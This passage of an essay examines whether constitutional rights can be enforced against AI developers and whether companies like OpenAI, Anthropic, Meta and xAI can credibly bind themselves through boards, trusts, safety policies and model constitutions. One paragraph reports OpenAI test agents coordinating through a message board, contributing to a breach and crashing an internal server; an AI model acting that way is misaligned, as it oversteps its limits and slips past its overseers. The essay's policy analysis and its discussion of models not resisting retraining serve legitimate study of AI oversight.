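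A law requiring every developer to pass the same tests would avoid the problem, because competitors wouldn't have to agree on anything. But President Trump dismissed the safety concerns in September 2026, and Altman reportedly told his employees that the industry would have to set up a standards body without relying on the US government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. If developers can only make an agreement for now, they could publish its terms, let smaller companies join, and leave each company to choose its own release dates. This would reduce the danger of a cartel, but much of the race would continue, since companies could still rush to release once they had passed the tests. An agreement on release dates would slow the race more, but it would also let a handful of executives decide how fast the technology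 arrives. Such an agreement should therefore need a public authority's approval, have a fixed end date, and allow outsiders to challenge it in court.

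## Can constitutional rights be enforced against AI companies?

An outsider who sues an AI company needs a legal right to rely on, and in most democracies the strongest rights are in the constitution. Suppose a freelance journalist uses a developer's model to transcribe interviews and search leaked documents. She writes several articles about a senator's campaign money, and a manager at the developer who supports the senator has her account closed. The company gives her no reasons and doesn't answer her emails.

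If officials had shut her out of a public archive for the same reason, she could sue them for violating her freedom of speech and would probably win. She would almost certainly lose a constitutional case against the developer in the United States, but would have a reasonable chance in Germany or South Africa.

### Why the First Amendment doesn't bind developers

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth extends the ban to the states. Neither restricts companies, because under the state action doctrine most constitutional rights in the US bind only government, with a few exceptions for private parties. The ban on slavery, unusually, binds everyone. The doctrine protects ordinary private freedom as well as corporate power. For example, a newspaper can reject a letter because the editor dislikes its politics, and a church can refuse to lend its hall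 to an atheist.

FindLaw's *First Amendment State Action Doctrine* lists the main exceptions. A private body may count as part of the state if it performs a function that only governments have traditionally performed, if the state requires the disputed act, if the two act together, or if the state set it up to pursue the state's own aims. If an agency had pressed the developer to close the journalist's account, she might have a case. But no official was involved, so she would have to argue that running a widely used AI model is a public function.

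### A town that belonged to a shipbuilder

Her best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned the whole town of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile with houses, streets, sewers, shops and a post office. The company paid the town's policeman, who was a deputy sheriff. Anyone could drive in from the public highway, and the town looked ordinary to visitors.

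Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, began handing out religious literature on the pavement near the post office. The company's notices banned soliciting without written permission, which she learned she would not get. When she refused to leave, the deputy arrested her. An Alabama court convicted her under a law that made it a crime to stay on someone's premises after a warning.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, started from the settled law that an ordinary town could not have banned Marsh's literature from its streets. The people of Chickasaw could not have done so either, even if they had jointly owned every house, shop and pavement. The Court had to decide whether a single company could do it because it held the title deeds. Alabama argued that the company was like a homeowner setting rules for guests. Black replied that "ownership does not always mean absolute dominion", and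 that an owner who opens his property to the public for his own benefit has to accept more limits on it. For instance, the private owner of a toll bridge can't run it as freely as a farmer runs his farm.

Black also reasoned that the residents, like any other citizens, had to make decisions about public affairs and needed uncensored information to do so. Many Americans had been in their position, since about half of the country's soft-coal miners lived in company houses in the early 1920s. Black concluded that freedom of religion and the press outweighed the company's property rights. Justice Stanley Reed dissented, complaining that the decision let people stay on private land against the owner's will as long as they were there to spread their religious views.

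The journalist's lawyer could adapt much of Black's opinion. OpenAI, for example, has opened its service to more than a billion people for its own benefit, and many of them now use it to learn about public affairs. But the shipbuilder ran nearly everything a town needs, while a developer supplies one service. The shipbuilder also needed Alabama's help to punish Marsh, whereas a developer can close an account with its own software, without a deputy or a judge. That makes the developer's decision harder to resist, but it leaves the journalist with less state action to cite.

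She could try to find state action in the law of contract and property, as Robert Hale's essay on coercion suggests. The Supreme Court did something like this in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), when it held that courts could not enforce agreements among homeowners never to sell to Black buyers. Courts have seldom applied that reasoning outside race cases, because if every use of property law counted as state action, a host who called the police to remove an insulting guest would have to respect the guest's freedom of speech.

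### From shopping centres to YouTube

For a while, it seemed that the company-town ruling might extend to other private property. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that a shopping centre in Pennsylvania was the equivalent of Chickasaw's business district, so its owner could not keep union pickets out. Black, who had written the company-town opinion, dissented from this use of it, pointing out that the shopping centre had no homes, sewage plant or post office.

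His view prevailed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hudgens v. National Labor Relations Board* (1976). Striking warehouse workers had picketed one of their employer's shoe shops inside a mall near Atlanta, and the manager threatened to have them arrested. The Court held that the First Amendment had "no part to play" in the dispute. It added that ordinary legislation could still protect people from a private company that tries to stop them speaking, and sent the case back to be decided under labour law. The National Labor Relations Board then ruled for the strikers.

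Two years before *Hudgens*, the Court decided a case much closer to the journalist's, *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*. In October 1971, the Metropolitan Edison Company cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity in York, Pennsylvania, claiming that she hadn't paid and had tampered with the meter. She said the company owed her notice, a hearing and a chance to pay. The company was the only electricity supplier in town, it sold something people can hardly live without, and the state regulated it in detail. The majority held that none of this made the company's decision the state's decision (edited opinions in Gillman, Graber and Whittington).

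Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent is still the best short argument for enforcing constitutional rights against companies. He accepted that courts usually have good reason to leave private bodies alone, because a varied private sector gives people more choice. But he could not see how that reason applied to "the only electric company in town". He warned that, on the majority's reasoning, the company could refuse to serve Black customers without violating the Constitution.

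In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court also rejected the argument that a private organisation becomes a state actor merely by hosting other people's speech. New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run Manhattan's public access television channels, which state law required to be open to everyone. The nonprofit suspended two producers from its services after they made a film criticising it. A majority of five held that the nonprofit was not a state actor. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that private owners often provide places for speech, such as a comedy club's open mic night or a grocer's noticeboard.

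Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the city had hired the nonprofit to do the city's job. She said that treating it as an ordinary regulated business was like calling a waiter an independent food seller whom the restaurant happens to regulate. Her argument would help people who encounter a developer's model through a public service. The Court had already held that a private doctor treating inmates acts for the state, so if a prison replaced some of its doctors with an AI system, the company running the system might well have constitutional duties to the prisoners. The majority accepted that exception, but it doesn't cover a journalist who bought her own subscription to a model.

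Prager University, a conservative media organisation, tested the doctrine against YouTube, which had tagged several dozen of its videos as unsuitable for Restricted Mode, a filter used by 1.5–2% of users. As quoted in Reason's *YouTube Isn't Bound by the First Amendment*, the federal appeals court held in 2020 that *Marsh* covered only owners who perform all the functions of a town, and that YouTube's enormous audience made no difference. In the court's view, the accepted public functions included running elections, operating a company town "and not much else".

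The test may be even harder to meet for people suing AI companies. The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2025) points out that the test almost contradicts itself, since a function that private bodies perform can hardly belong exclusively to the state. The function must also be one that governments have traditionally performed, and they have no tradition of running general-purpose AI models. The newer a company's power is, the less likely it is to meet the test, however much people come to depend on it.

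### The companies have rights too

The state action doctrine treats developers as private, so they can claim constitutional rights of their own. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in the Prager case that YouTube has a First Amendment right to manage its site as it sees fit. If that right extends to AI companies, it could block some laws meant to help their users.

In 2021, Florida barred the largest social media platforms from banning candidates for office and from suppressing news organisations because of what they published. Texas passed a related law against viewpoint discrimination. As the Civitas Institute recounts, lower courts disagreed about whether these laws were constitutional. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when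 it compiles other people's posts into a feed under its own rules, and that a state can't override those choices to produce what it considers a better balance of opinions.

*First Amendment Inversion* describes how the political sides switched positions in this litigation. Conservatives, who used to insist on a strict line between public and private, defended laws that restricted private companies' control over speech. Whether people see the state or the companies as the greater threat seems to depend partly on whose speech the companies are removing.

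*Moody* largely left open how the First Amendment applies to AI. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool determine what counts as hateful. The question applies even more strongly to a chatbot, because nobody at the company reads its answer before the user does.

The best-known ruling on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words comes from a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, but Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (Brittain, 2025) quotes her finding that the defendants had failed to explain why "words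 strung together by an LLM" are speech.

The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* said only that she was not prepared to call the chatbot's output speech at that stage. She also found that users have a right to receive the chatbot's words and that the company could assert that right for them, according to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. An agreement ended the dispute in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

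AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, which favours treating chatbot output as protected speech, predicts that doing so would defeat most negligence claims like Garcia's, unless the victim could meet the demanding test for incitement to violence. Two works of advocacy disagree about how much protection applies. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the public's right to receive information and on *Moody*, which he thinks protects developers' choices of training data, training goals and safeguards. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbots serve individual users and have much weaker protection than social media, so legislatures may require age checks, parental oversight and transparency.

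Barthold has the stronger case on rules about what a model may say. If a legislature could order a model to praise its tax policy because no human wrote the sentences, people who rely on the model for information would be badly served. But his argument doesn't settle the journalist's case. A newspaper's right to choose its articles has never exempted it from laws on which subscribers it may refuse. A developer might answer that each reply is custom writing, and cite the Court's 2023 decision that Colorado could not make a website designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. That answer would be more convincing if the company objected to writing a particular text than if it objected to articles the customer had published elsewhere.

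### How a German judge would approach it

Some legal systems apply constitutional rights between private parties, which lawyers call horizontal effect. It can be direct, where one private party can sue another under the constitution, or indirect, where judges use the constitution to interpret private law.

Germany applies constitutional rights to private parties mainly indirectly, an approach that began with a dispute over a film. In 1950 Erich Lüth, a press official in Hamburg, called for a boycott of a romance directed by Veit Harlan, who had made the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süss* for the Nazis. The romance's producer and distributor got an injunction under a civil code provision against deliberately harming others in an immoral way. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the injunction and ruled that Lüth was free to call for the boycott. The judges said that basic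 rights mainly protect citizens from the state, but also express values that should influence all law. A civil court that decides what "immoral" means therefore has to consider freedom of speech.

The constitutional court went further in April 2018, in a case about a stadium ban. Police had investigated a teenage Bayern Munich supporter after a disturbance at a match in Duisburg, and the host club banned him from stadiums all over Germany. The ban stayed in place after prosecutors dropped the case. The court held that private parties don't normally have to treat people equally, but that someone who opens an event to the general public may not exclude people arbitrarily if this shuts them out of a significant part of social life. The organiser has to look into the facts, normally hear the person first, and give reasons on request. The fan still lost, because the club had enough grounds to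 fear that he would cause trouble.

In 2021 Germany's highest civil court applied similar reasoning to Facebook. It struck down terms of service that let the company remove posts and suspend accounts without an adequate procedure. The court required Facebook to notify users before suspending their accounts, explain why, and let them respond.

The journalist could use all three decisions. She would sue on her contract and ask the judge to interpret its termination clause in light of press freedom and equal treatment. The developer would claim its own freedom to choose its customers. The judge would probably ask how open the service is and how much she loses by being excluded. If she could quickly switch to an equally good model, the comparison with stadiums would be weak. If her work depended on the account, she would have a good chance of getting reasons and a hearing. She might also get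 the account back, unless the company could show, for example, that she had tried to use the model to break into the senator's phone.

### Suing a company directly

EU law occasionally lets people enforce fundamental rights directly against private parties. In 1976 the European Court of Justice held that the treaty rule on equal pay covers private employers, and that Gabrielle Defrenne, a flight attendant, could rely on it in her case against the airline Sabena. In 2018 it held that Vera Egenberger, whom a Protestant organisation had turned down for a job, could rely on the ban on religious discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

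The journalist would probably do better with the German argument than with the Charter. The Charter also mentions political opinion, but it applies to national law only where that law falls within the scope of EU law, and most of the successful cases have concerned work. No EU directive gives her a general right to buy services without political discrimination.

South Africa's constitution is much more direct. Under section 8(2), a provision of the Bill of Rights binds people and companies if it is applicable, given the nature of the right and of the duty it would impose. The drafters knew that private employers, landlords and clubs had helped maintain apartheid. In 2002 the Constitutional Court held that freedom of expression could apply directly in a politician's defamation suit against a newspaper.

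A later decision helps the journalist more. A private school in Johannesburg cancelled its contract with the parents of two boys because the father had behaved badly at school sports events. The contract let either side cancel with a term's notice, but in 2020 the Constitutional Court held that the school had violated the boys' rights by ending their schooling there without considering their interests or giving them a chance to be heard. A judge could treat the developer's termination clause similarly, though a journalist's claim to an AI account is weaker than a child's claim to schooling. The judge would also have to weigh the developer's rights, and may limit the journalist's rights where that is reasonable.

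### What the Digital Services Act covers

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, puts part of this protection into ordinary legislation. Article 14 requires online intermediaries to publish their restrictions on users' content and to enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights, including media freedom. Article 17 requires reasons for many restrictions, including account closures. Larger platforms must also offer an internal appeal.

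Courts can enforce the duties in the EU's Digital Services Act. In 2024 an Amsterdam court held that X had broken the Act by making a Dutch user's account harder to find without properly explaining why.

It is unclear how far Article 14 applies to AI chat services. It covers intermediaries, which the Act defines as services that carry or store information supplied by their users, while a chatbot mostly writes its own answers. Some features fit the definition better, such as storing a user's files, publishing chatbots made by users, and searching the web. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature, well above the 45 million at which the European Commission can impose extra duties on a search engine. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into xAI's chatbot Grok, but Grok was built into X, a social network the Act already covered.

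Article 14 seems to cover some parts of an AI service and not others. The journalist could argue that the developer hosted her information by storing her leaked documents. Even then, the duty to give reasons applies when a company says that a user's content is illegal or breaks its terms. It might not cover a manager who closed her account over articles she had published elsewhere, although his motive is worse.

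### Should judges extend these rights to developers?

The argument for extending this distrust to private developers is that people need protection from certain kinds of power, whoever holds it. A developer may control something that people depend on, decide at its discretion who gets it, and offer no appeal. Marshall argued in his dissent that the usual defence of private freedom weakens as alternatives disappear. The journalist can currently take her work to several other developers, so she isn't in Catherine Jackson's position, but a business that has rebuilt itself around one model is closer to it.

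One argument against enforcing constitutional rights against AI companies is that the same rule might bind other private bodies. If courts treated every widely used AI service as a state actor, a Catholic charity with a popular chatbot might have to let it argue for atheism. Courts could limit the rule to services above a certain size, but judges would have to decide what size, and for which services, without any vote. Goldman, in *YouTube Isn't a State Actor (DUH)*, warns that treating internet services as state actors would greatly expand government control of speech, because judges would second-guess private editorial decisions.

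Harmful uses are the hardest problem. An American government that provides a forum for speech can't exclude an opinion because it is hateful, and it can punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to incite it and are likely to do so soon. If a developer had to follow the same rules, it could probably still refuse to give instructions for building a bomb, but it would have much more trouble refusing to write thousands of pages of racist propaganda. The Supreme Court said in *Hudgens* that if a shopping centre really were equivalent to a town, its owner could not choose which messages to allow.

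This objection is much weaker against the kind of right that Jackson claimed. She asked Metropolitan Edison only to warn her and hear her side before it cut off the power, not to be neutral between opinions. A developer could give the journalist a warning and a hearing and still keep all its rules about what the model may write. German courts have moved in this direction by focusing on reasons and procedure. Marshall complained that American law makes this difficult, because the Court used the same test for state action no matter which right was at stake.

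### A law on reasons and appeals

A legislature can draw that distinction more easily than a court. It could require the largest developers to give notice and reasons before closing an account, have someone who didn't make the first decision hear an appeal, and let the customer take the case to an independent tribunal. It could exempt small companies and individual refusals to answer. It could also let a developer suspend an account immediately, and withhold details, when it suspects an attack.

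Other industries have had rules like these for decades. Jackson lost in 1974, but a few years later Pennsylvania's utility regulator adopted rules that generally require a company to give ten days' written notice and deal with any dispute before cutting off a household. American lenders have had to explain refusals of credit since the 1970s. In Europe, data protection law often gives people a right to human review when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. That right would help the blind man whom a fraud filter locks out by mistake, but not the journalist, because a manager decided her case.

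Being given a reason would especially help her because she only suspects why she lost her account, and a ban on political discrimination is of little use if she can't show that any took place. The developer could lie, but her lawyer could check the reason it gave. If it said that she had shared her password, its own records should show whether she had. To win, she would still need a substantive rule against what the developer did. Seattle, for example, forbids businesses open to the public to discriminate by political ideology, though applying that rule to a national AI service might be difficult.

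The First Amendment could be an obstacle even to a modest law. Florida's statute required platforms to explain each removal to the user, and an appeals court thought this so burdensome that it would probably discourage platforms from moderating at all. Another appeals court upheld similar duties in Texas, and the Supreme Court left the question open in *Moody*. A law that required explanations for closed accounts would require far fewer of them than one that covered removed comments, which number in the hundreds of millions on YouTube. It would also interfere less with the company's own expression, so it should have a better chance in court.

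The law is also politically vulnerable, because legislators can repeal it and the journalist's work often angers them. If the senator's party repealed it after her next series, she would have no constitutional claim in the United States, though she would in Germany or South Africa.

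## Can an AI company bind itself well enough to be trusted?

A developer could promise the journalist reasons and a hearing without a new law. But it could also drop the promise when the senator's friends complain, so the promise protects her only if the company has made it hard to break.

Self-binding is when a power holder creates rules or bodies meant to stop it from acting as it may later wish to. OpenAI and Anthropic do more of this than most businesses. Each has given a body with a public purpose the power to choose directors, and each publishes rules for its own conduct and for its models. Several of these commitments have already come under strain, which provides some evidence of how well they hold.

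### Ulysses and the Stuart kings

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment in 1979. Spinoza had already applied the story to kings, in a passage that Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes. A king can instruct his judges to disregard any later command that breaks the established laws, and judges who do so are carrying out his earlier order.

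Elster later doubted that politics works this way. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". He thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. When a company announces that it has bound itself, one should check whether the commitment mostly constrains others.

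In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) explain what makes a ruler's promise believable. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year ended, he paid the interest but kept the principal and forced the lenders to renew the loan. The Crown later cut the rate to 8% and didn't repay the principal until 1628.

A king who hopes to borrow again has some reason to pay his debts. North and Weingast argue that this concern for reputation fails when the king most needs money, because a ruler who may lose a war cares little about next year's loan. It can also fail when he finds another lender. Edward I seized the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants could lend him more.

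After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament could audit how the government spent its money, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Two kings had recently lost their thrones, so the threat of removal was believable. These constraints seem to have made lenders more willing to lend. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The borrowing was mostly to pay for a war, but earlier kings had wanted to borrow for wars too and couldn't.

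Stasavage (2002) argues in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* that giving several bodies a veto makes a government's promises more credible only under some alignments of partisan interests. If the people holding the veto would gain from a default, lenders are no safer.

This history suggests asking who can enforce an AI company's commitment, who can amend it, who can see a breach, and what the company would lose by breaching it. Stasavage's point applies to the first question, because whoever can enforce the commitment must also want to.

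### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it set up a business in 2019 to raise money, it capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. They could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors.

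OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but explaining very little else. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars without getting a seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, which made the staff's threat of a mass walkout credible. Within five days the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

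OpenAI's board had the legal authority it needed, but using it would have destroyed the company. When Parliament removed James II, it had William and Mary ready to replace him. OpenAI's directors had no replacement workforce, and removing Altman endangered a sale in which employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion.

This doesn't show that greed defeated safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired later concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal, so the staff may have been right to oppose it. The directors said so little that outsiders couldn't tell whether Altman had broken a commitment, which made it much harder for anyone to take the board's side.

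### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have sued to stop it. The final version, completed in October 2025, made the business a public benefit corporation and kept the nonprofit in charge. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, still considers the change contrary to OpenAI's mission, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

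OpenAI set out its commitments in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The bigger change from 2023 is that someone outside OpenAI can enforce this. The attorney general can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. He meets senior staff every quarter and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the most important changes. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control. The notice doesn't give him a veto, but it does give him time to ask a judge to intervene.

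Enforcement still depends on one elected official. The same memorandum records OpenAI's plans to hire more Californians and generate more tax revenue, and its promise to keep its headquarters in the state. An official who has just secured those jobs has a reason not to quarrel with the company that provides them, as Lindblom would have predicted. The memorandum also sets no fixed penalty for a breach.

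Some evidence suggests that the safety committee does its job. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its questions had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) finds this encouraging, but doubts that the committee oversaw the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents had been using their message board since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff.

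The two boards also overlap almost completely. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, must not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, with about a month to go, every nonprofit director except Kolter was still supervising a company they also directed. They may be conscientious, but Stasavage's point applies, because a second veto adds little when the same people hold both.

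OpenAI is reportedly considering going public in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Selling shares wouldn't by itself end the nonprofit's control of the company, which comes from a special class of stock that only the nonprofit can decide to give up. But public shareholders might well want the nonprofit to give up that stock.

### Anthropic's trust and Anthropic's founders

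Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, describes a more elaborate arrangement in its prospectus. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds one share that elects four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves and would have to act through the directors they choose.

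The seven founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, however many shares the public buys. Each founder gets one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can outvote all public shareholders combined. If fewer than three founders remain in their group for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

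Seip's remark fits the founders' share well, which binds the investors and leaves the founders free. There is still a good argument for the share, because investors might otherwise force the company to stop spending on safety. Anthropic warned them that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). But a liberal who wants a check on Amodei and his colleagues has to look to the Trust.

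How well the Trust works as a check depends on who can change it. Anthropic has said since 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the Trust without the trustees' agreement, and presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The employees' special voting shares go almost entirely to people who have pledged stock to charity, some of whom may care about the mission more than the founders do. But OpenAI's staff also believed in a mission, and in 2023 they sided with their chief executive.

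The listing makes a breach easier to see, because Anthropic has had to describe its voting arrangements, its debts and the dangers of its models in a document that investors can sue over if it misleads them. The listing also changes who can enforce the public purpose. Under Delaware law, members of the public can't sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, but shareholders can if they own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, whereas 2% of the company would have cost about $22 billion.

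A pension fund worried about biological weapons could therefore sue, and so could a hedge fund that thought Anthropic was spending too much on preventing them, because the directors have to weigh profits too. Neither fund would win easily, since judges usually defer to directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest.

The listing also brings financial pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion, so the commitments equal more than thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Unlike a bankrupt Stuart king, the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But it has planned for very fast growth, and a long pause would be much more expensive now than when it was a small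 laboratory.

Less reassuringly, the filing shows that Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some rules on independence because the Trust's control of the board makes it a "controlled company." KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. The Trust is meant to restrain Anthropic's managers, but the company has used the Trust's control to give one of them a role in choosing directors.

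### Founders with nobody above them

Mark Zuckerberg has more than 60% of the votes at Meta, according to *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), an advocacy piece from Americans for Financial Reform. If he promised to hold back dangerous models, he would also enforce the promise and decide when to amend it. Elon Musk is in a similar position at xAI through SpaceX, whose listing in June 2026 concentrated power in him.

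xAI did once have a formal public purpose, because Musk set it up in Nevada as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024. For more than a year hardly anyone outside the company seems to have noticed, and during part of that time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission.

A founder who can't be voted out can accept a delay that might get another chief executive fired, but he decides whether to do so. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings. The shareholders had no way to make Zuckerberg act, and people who could take legal action against the company had more success.

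Founders can also press states to change the law that governs them. Renta says that in 2025, after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to incorporate elsewhere, Delaware made it easier for company insiders to escape scrutiny of deals that benefit them. Brandeis complained about New Jersey for much the same reason.

Meta has bound itself firmly in one area, content moderation. Its Oversight Board reviews individual decisions to remove or keep posts, and Meta must obey the rulings. In one recent case, the Board made Meta restore a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by one of the Board's founding members, recommends the Board as a model for AI companies, while acknowledging that Meta provides all its funding and can ignore its general recommendations. Restoring a video also costs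 Meta almost nothing, and the company has never agreed to a board that could stop a new model, which would cost it a great deal.

### A pledge to pause, and some pauses

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. It removed the promise in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it no longer made sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its rivals.

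Kaplan's reason is serious. If Anthropic stopped and a less careful company carried on, the hospital patient would be no safer, and Anthropic would have less influence over what happened next. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, including when a rival is catching up.

Anthropic publishes the policy, so everyone could see the change. But Anthropic's own board could make it, nobody outside the company could challenge it in court, and the only obvious consequence was some bad publicity. Just Security notes that the change came while many people were praising Amodei for standing up to the US government.

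Later that year both companies did stop some of their work. In August OpenAI paused part of Astra's training and testing when the model approached the "critical" level of cyber capability, and it delayed its largest training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest models.

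These pauses count in the companies' favour. Anthropic stopped work six months after it gave up its pledge, so a company may behave well without a promise. But each company decided for itself when to stop, what counted as a repair and when to start again. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had promised to add safeguards for critical models to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, before any model reached that level. OpenAI classed Astra as critical before adding them, and restarted its largest run with safeguards that the group describes as improvised.

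OpenAI's second safety document may be the best evidence of how enforcement affects a company's promises. OpenAI published this Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules, and California can penalise it for breaking the framework. Not For Private Gain compared the framework with OpenAI's older policy and found that it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level and barely covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. The group sees these omissions as a sign of weak commitment to the older policy. A cautious lawyer might recommend the same omissions to a sincere company, since nobody wants to be fined for missing an ambitious target. Either way, OpenAI promised less in the document that a government can enforce.

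### Rules for the models

A company can also try to bind itself through its models. If AI could one day replace the soldiers and civil servants a ruler needs, as Davidson and colleagues fear, it will matter what the AI refuses to do.

Anthropic addressed this in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 and uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with one, even if the request comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether someone is gaining it openly and through a fair process such as an election, and whether courts or the press can still check it. A separate rule, which no instruction can override, forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme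 and illegitimate control over society.

OpenAI's commitments are more general. In the late 2025 version of its Model Spec, it promises not to let people use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes.

Claude's position resembles that of Spinoza's judges, who defy the king on the king's own instructions. But Anthropic can retrain Claude, a power no king has over his judges' minds. The constitution says that if Anthropic's official processes were engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping, but even then it should not lie, sabotage the company's work or resist retraining. Anthropic has a good reason for this rule, since a model that fought its maker whenever it suspected tyranny would be very dangerous if it was mistaken, and nobody would be able to correct it.

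The clause protects people much better against plotters who can't retrain Claude than against those who can. Claude might refuse to help an executive who can use it but not retrain it, or a general who buys access. If the company's leaders agreed to change the model, the clause would only delay them, though colleagues might notice the retraining and report it. Outsiders probably wouldn't notice, because a published constitution doesn't let them check which models the company has trained on it. Anthropic says that the document covers its general-access models and that some specialised ones don't fully fit it.

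### A constitution without a people

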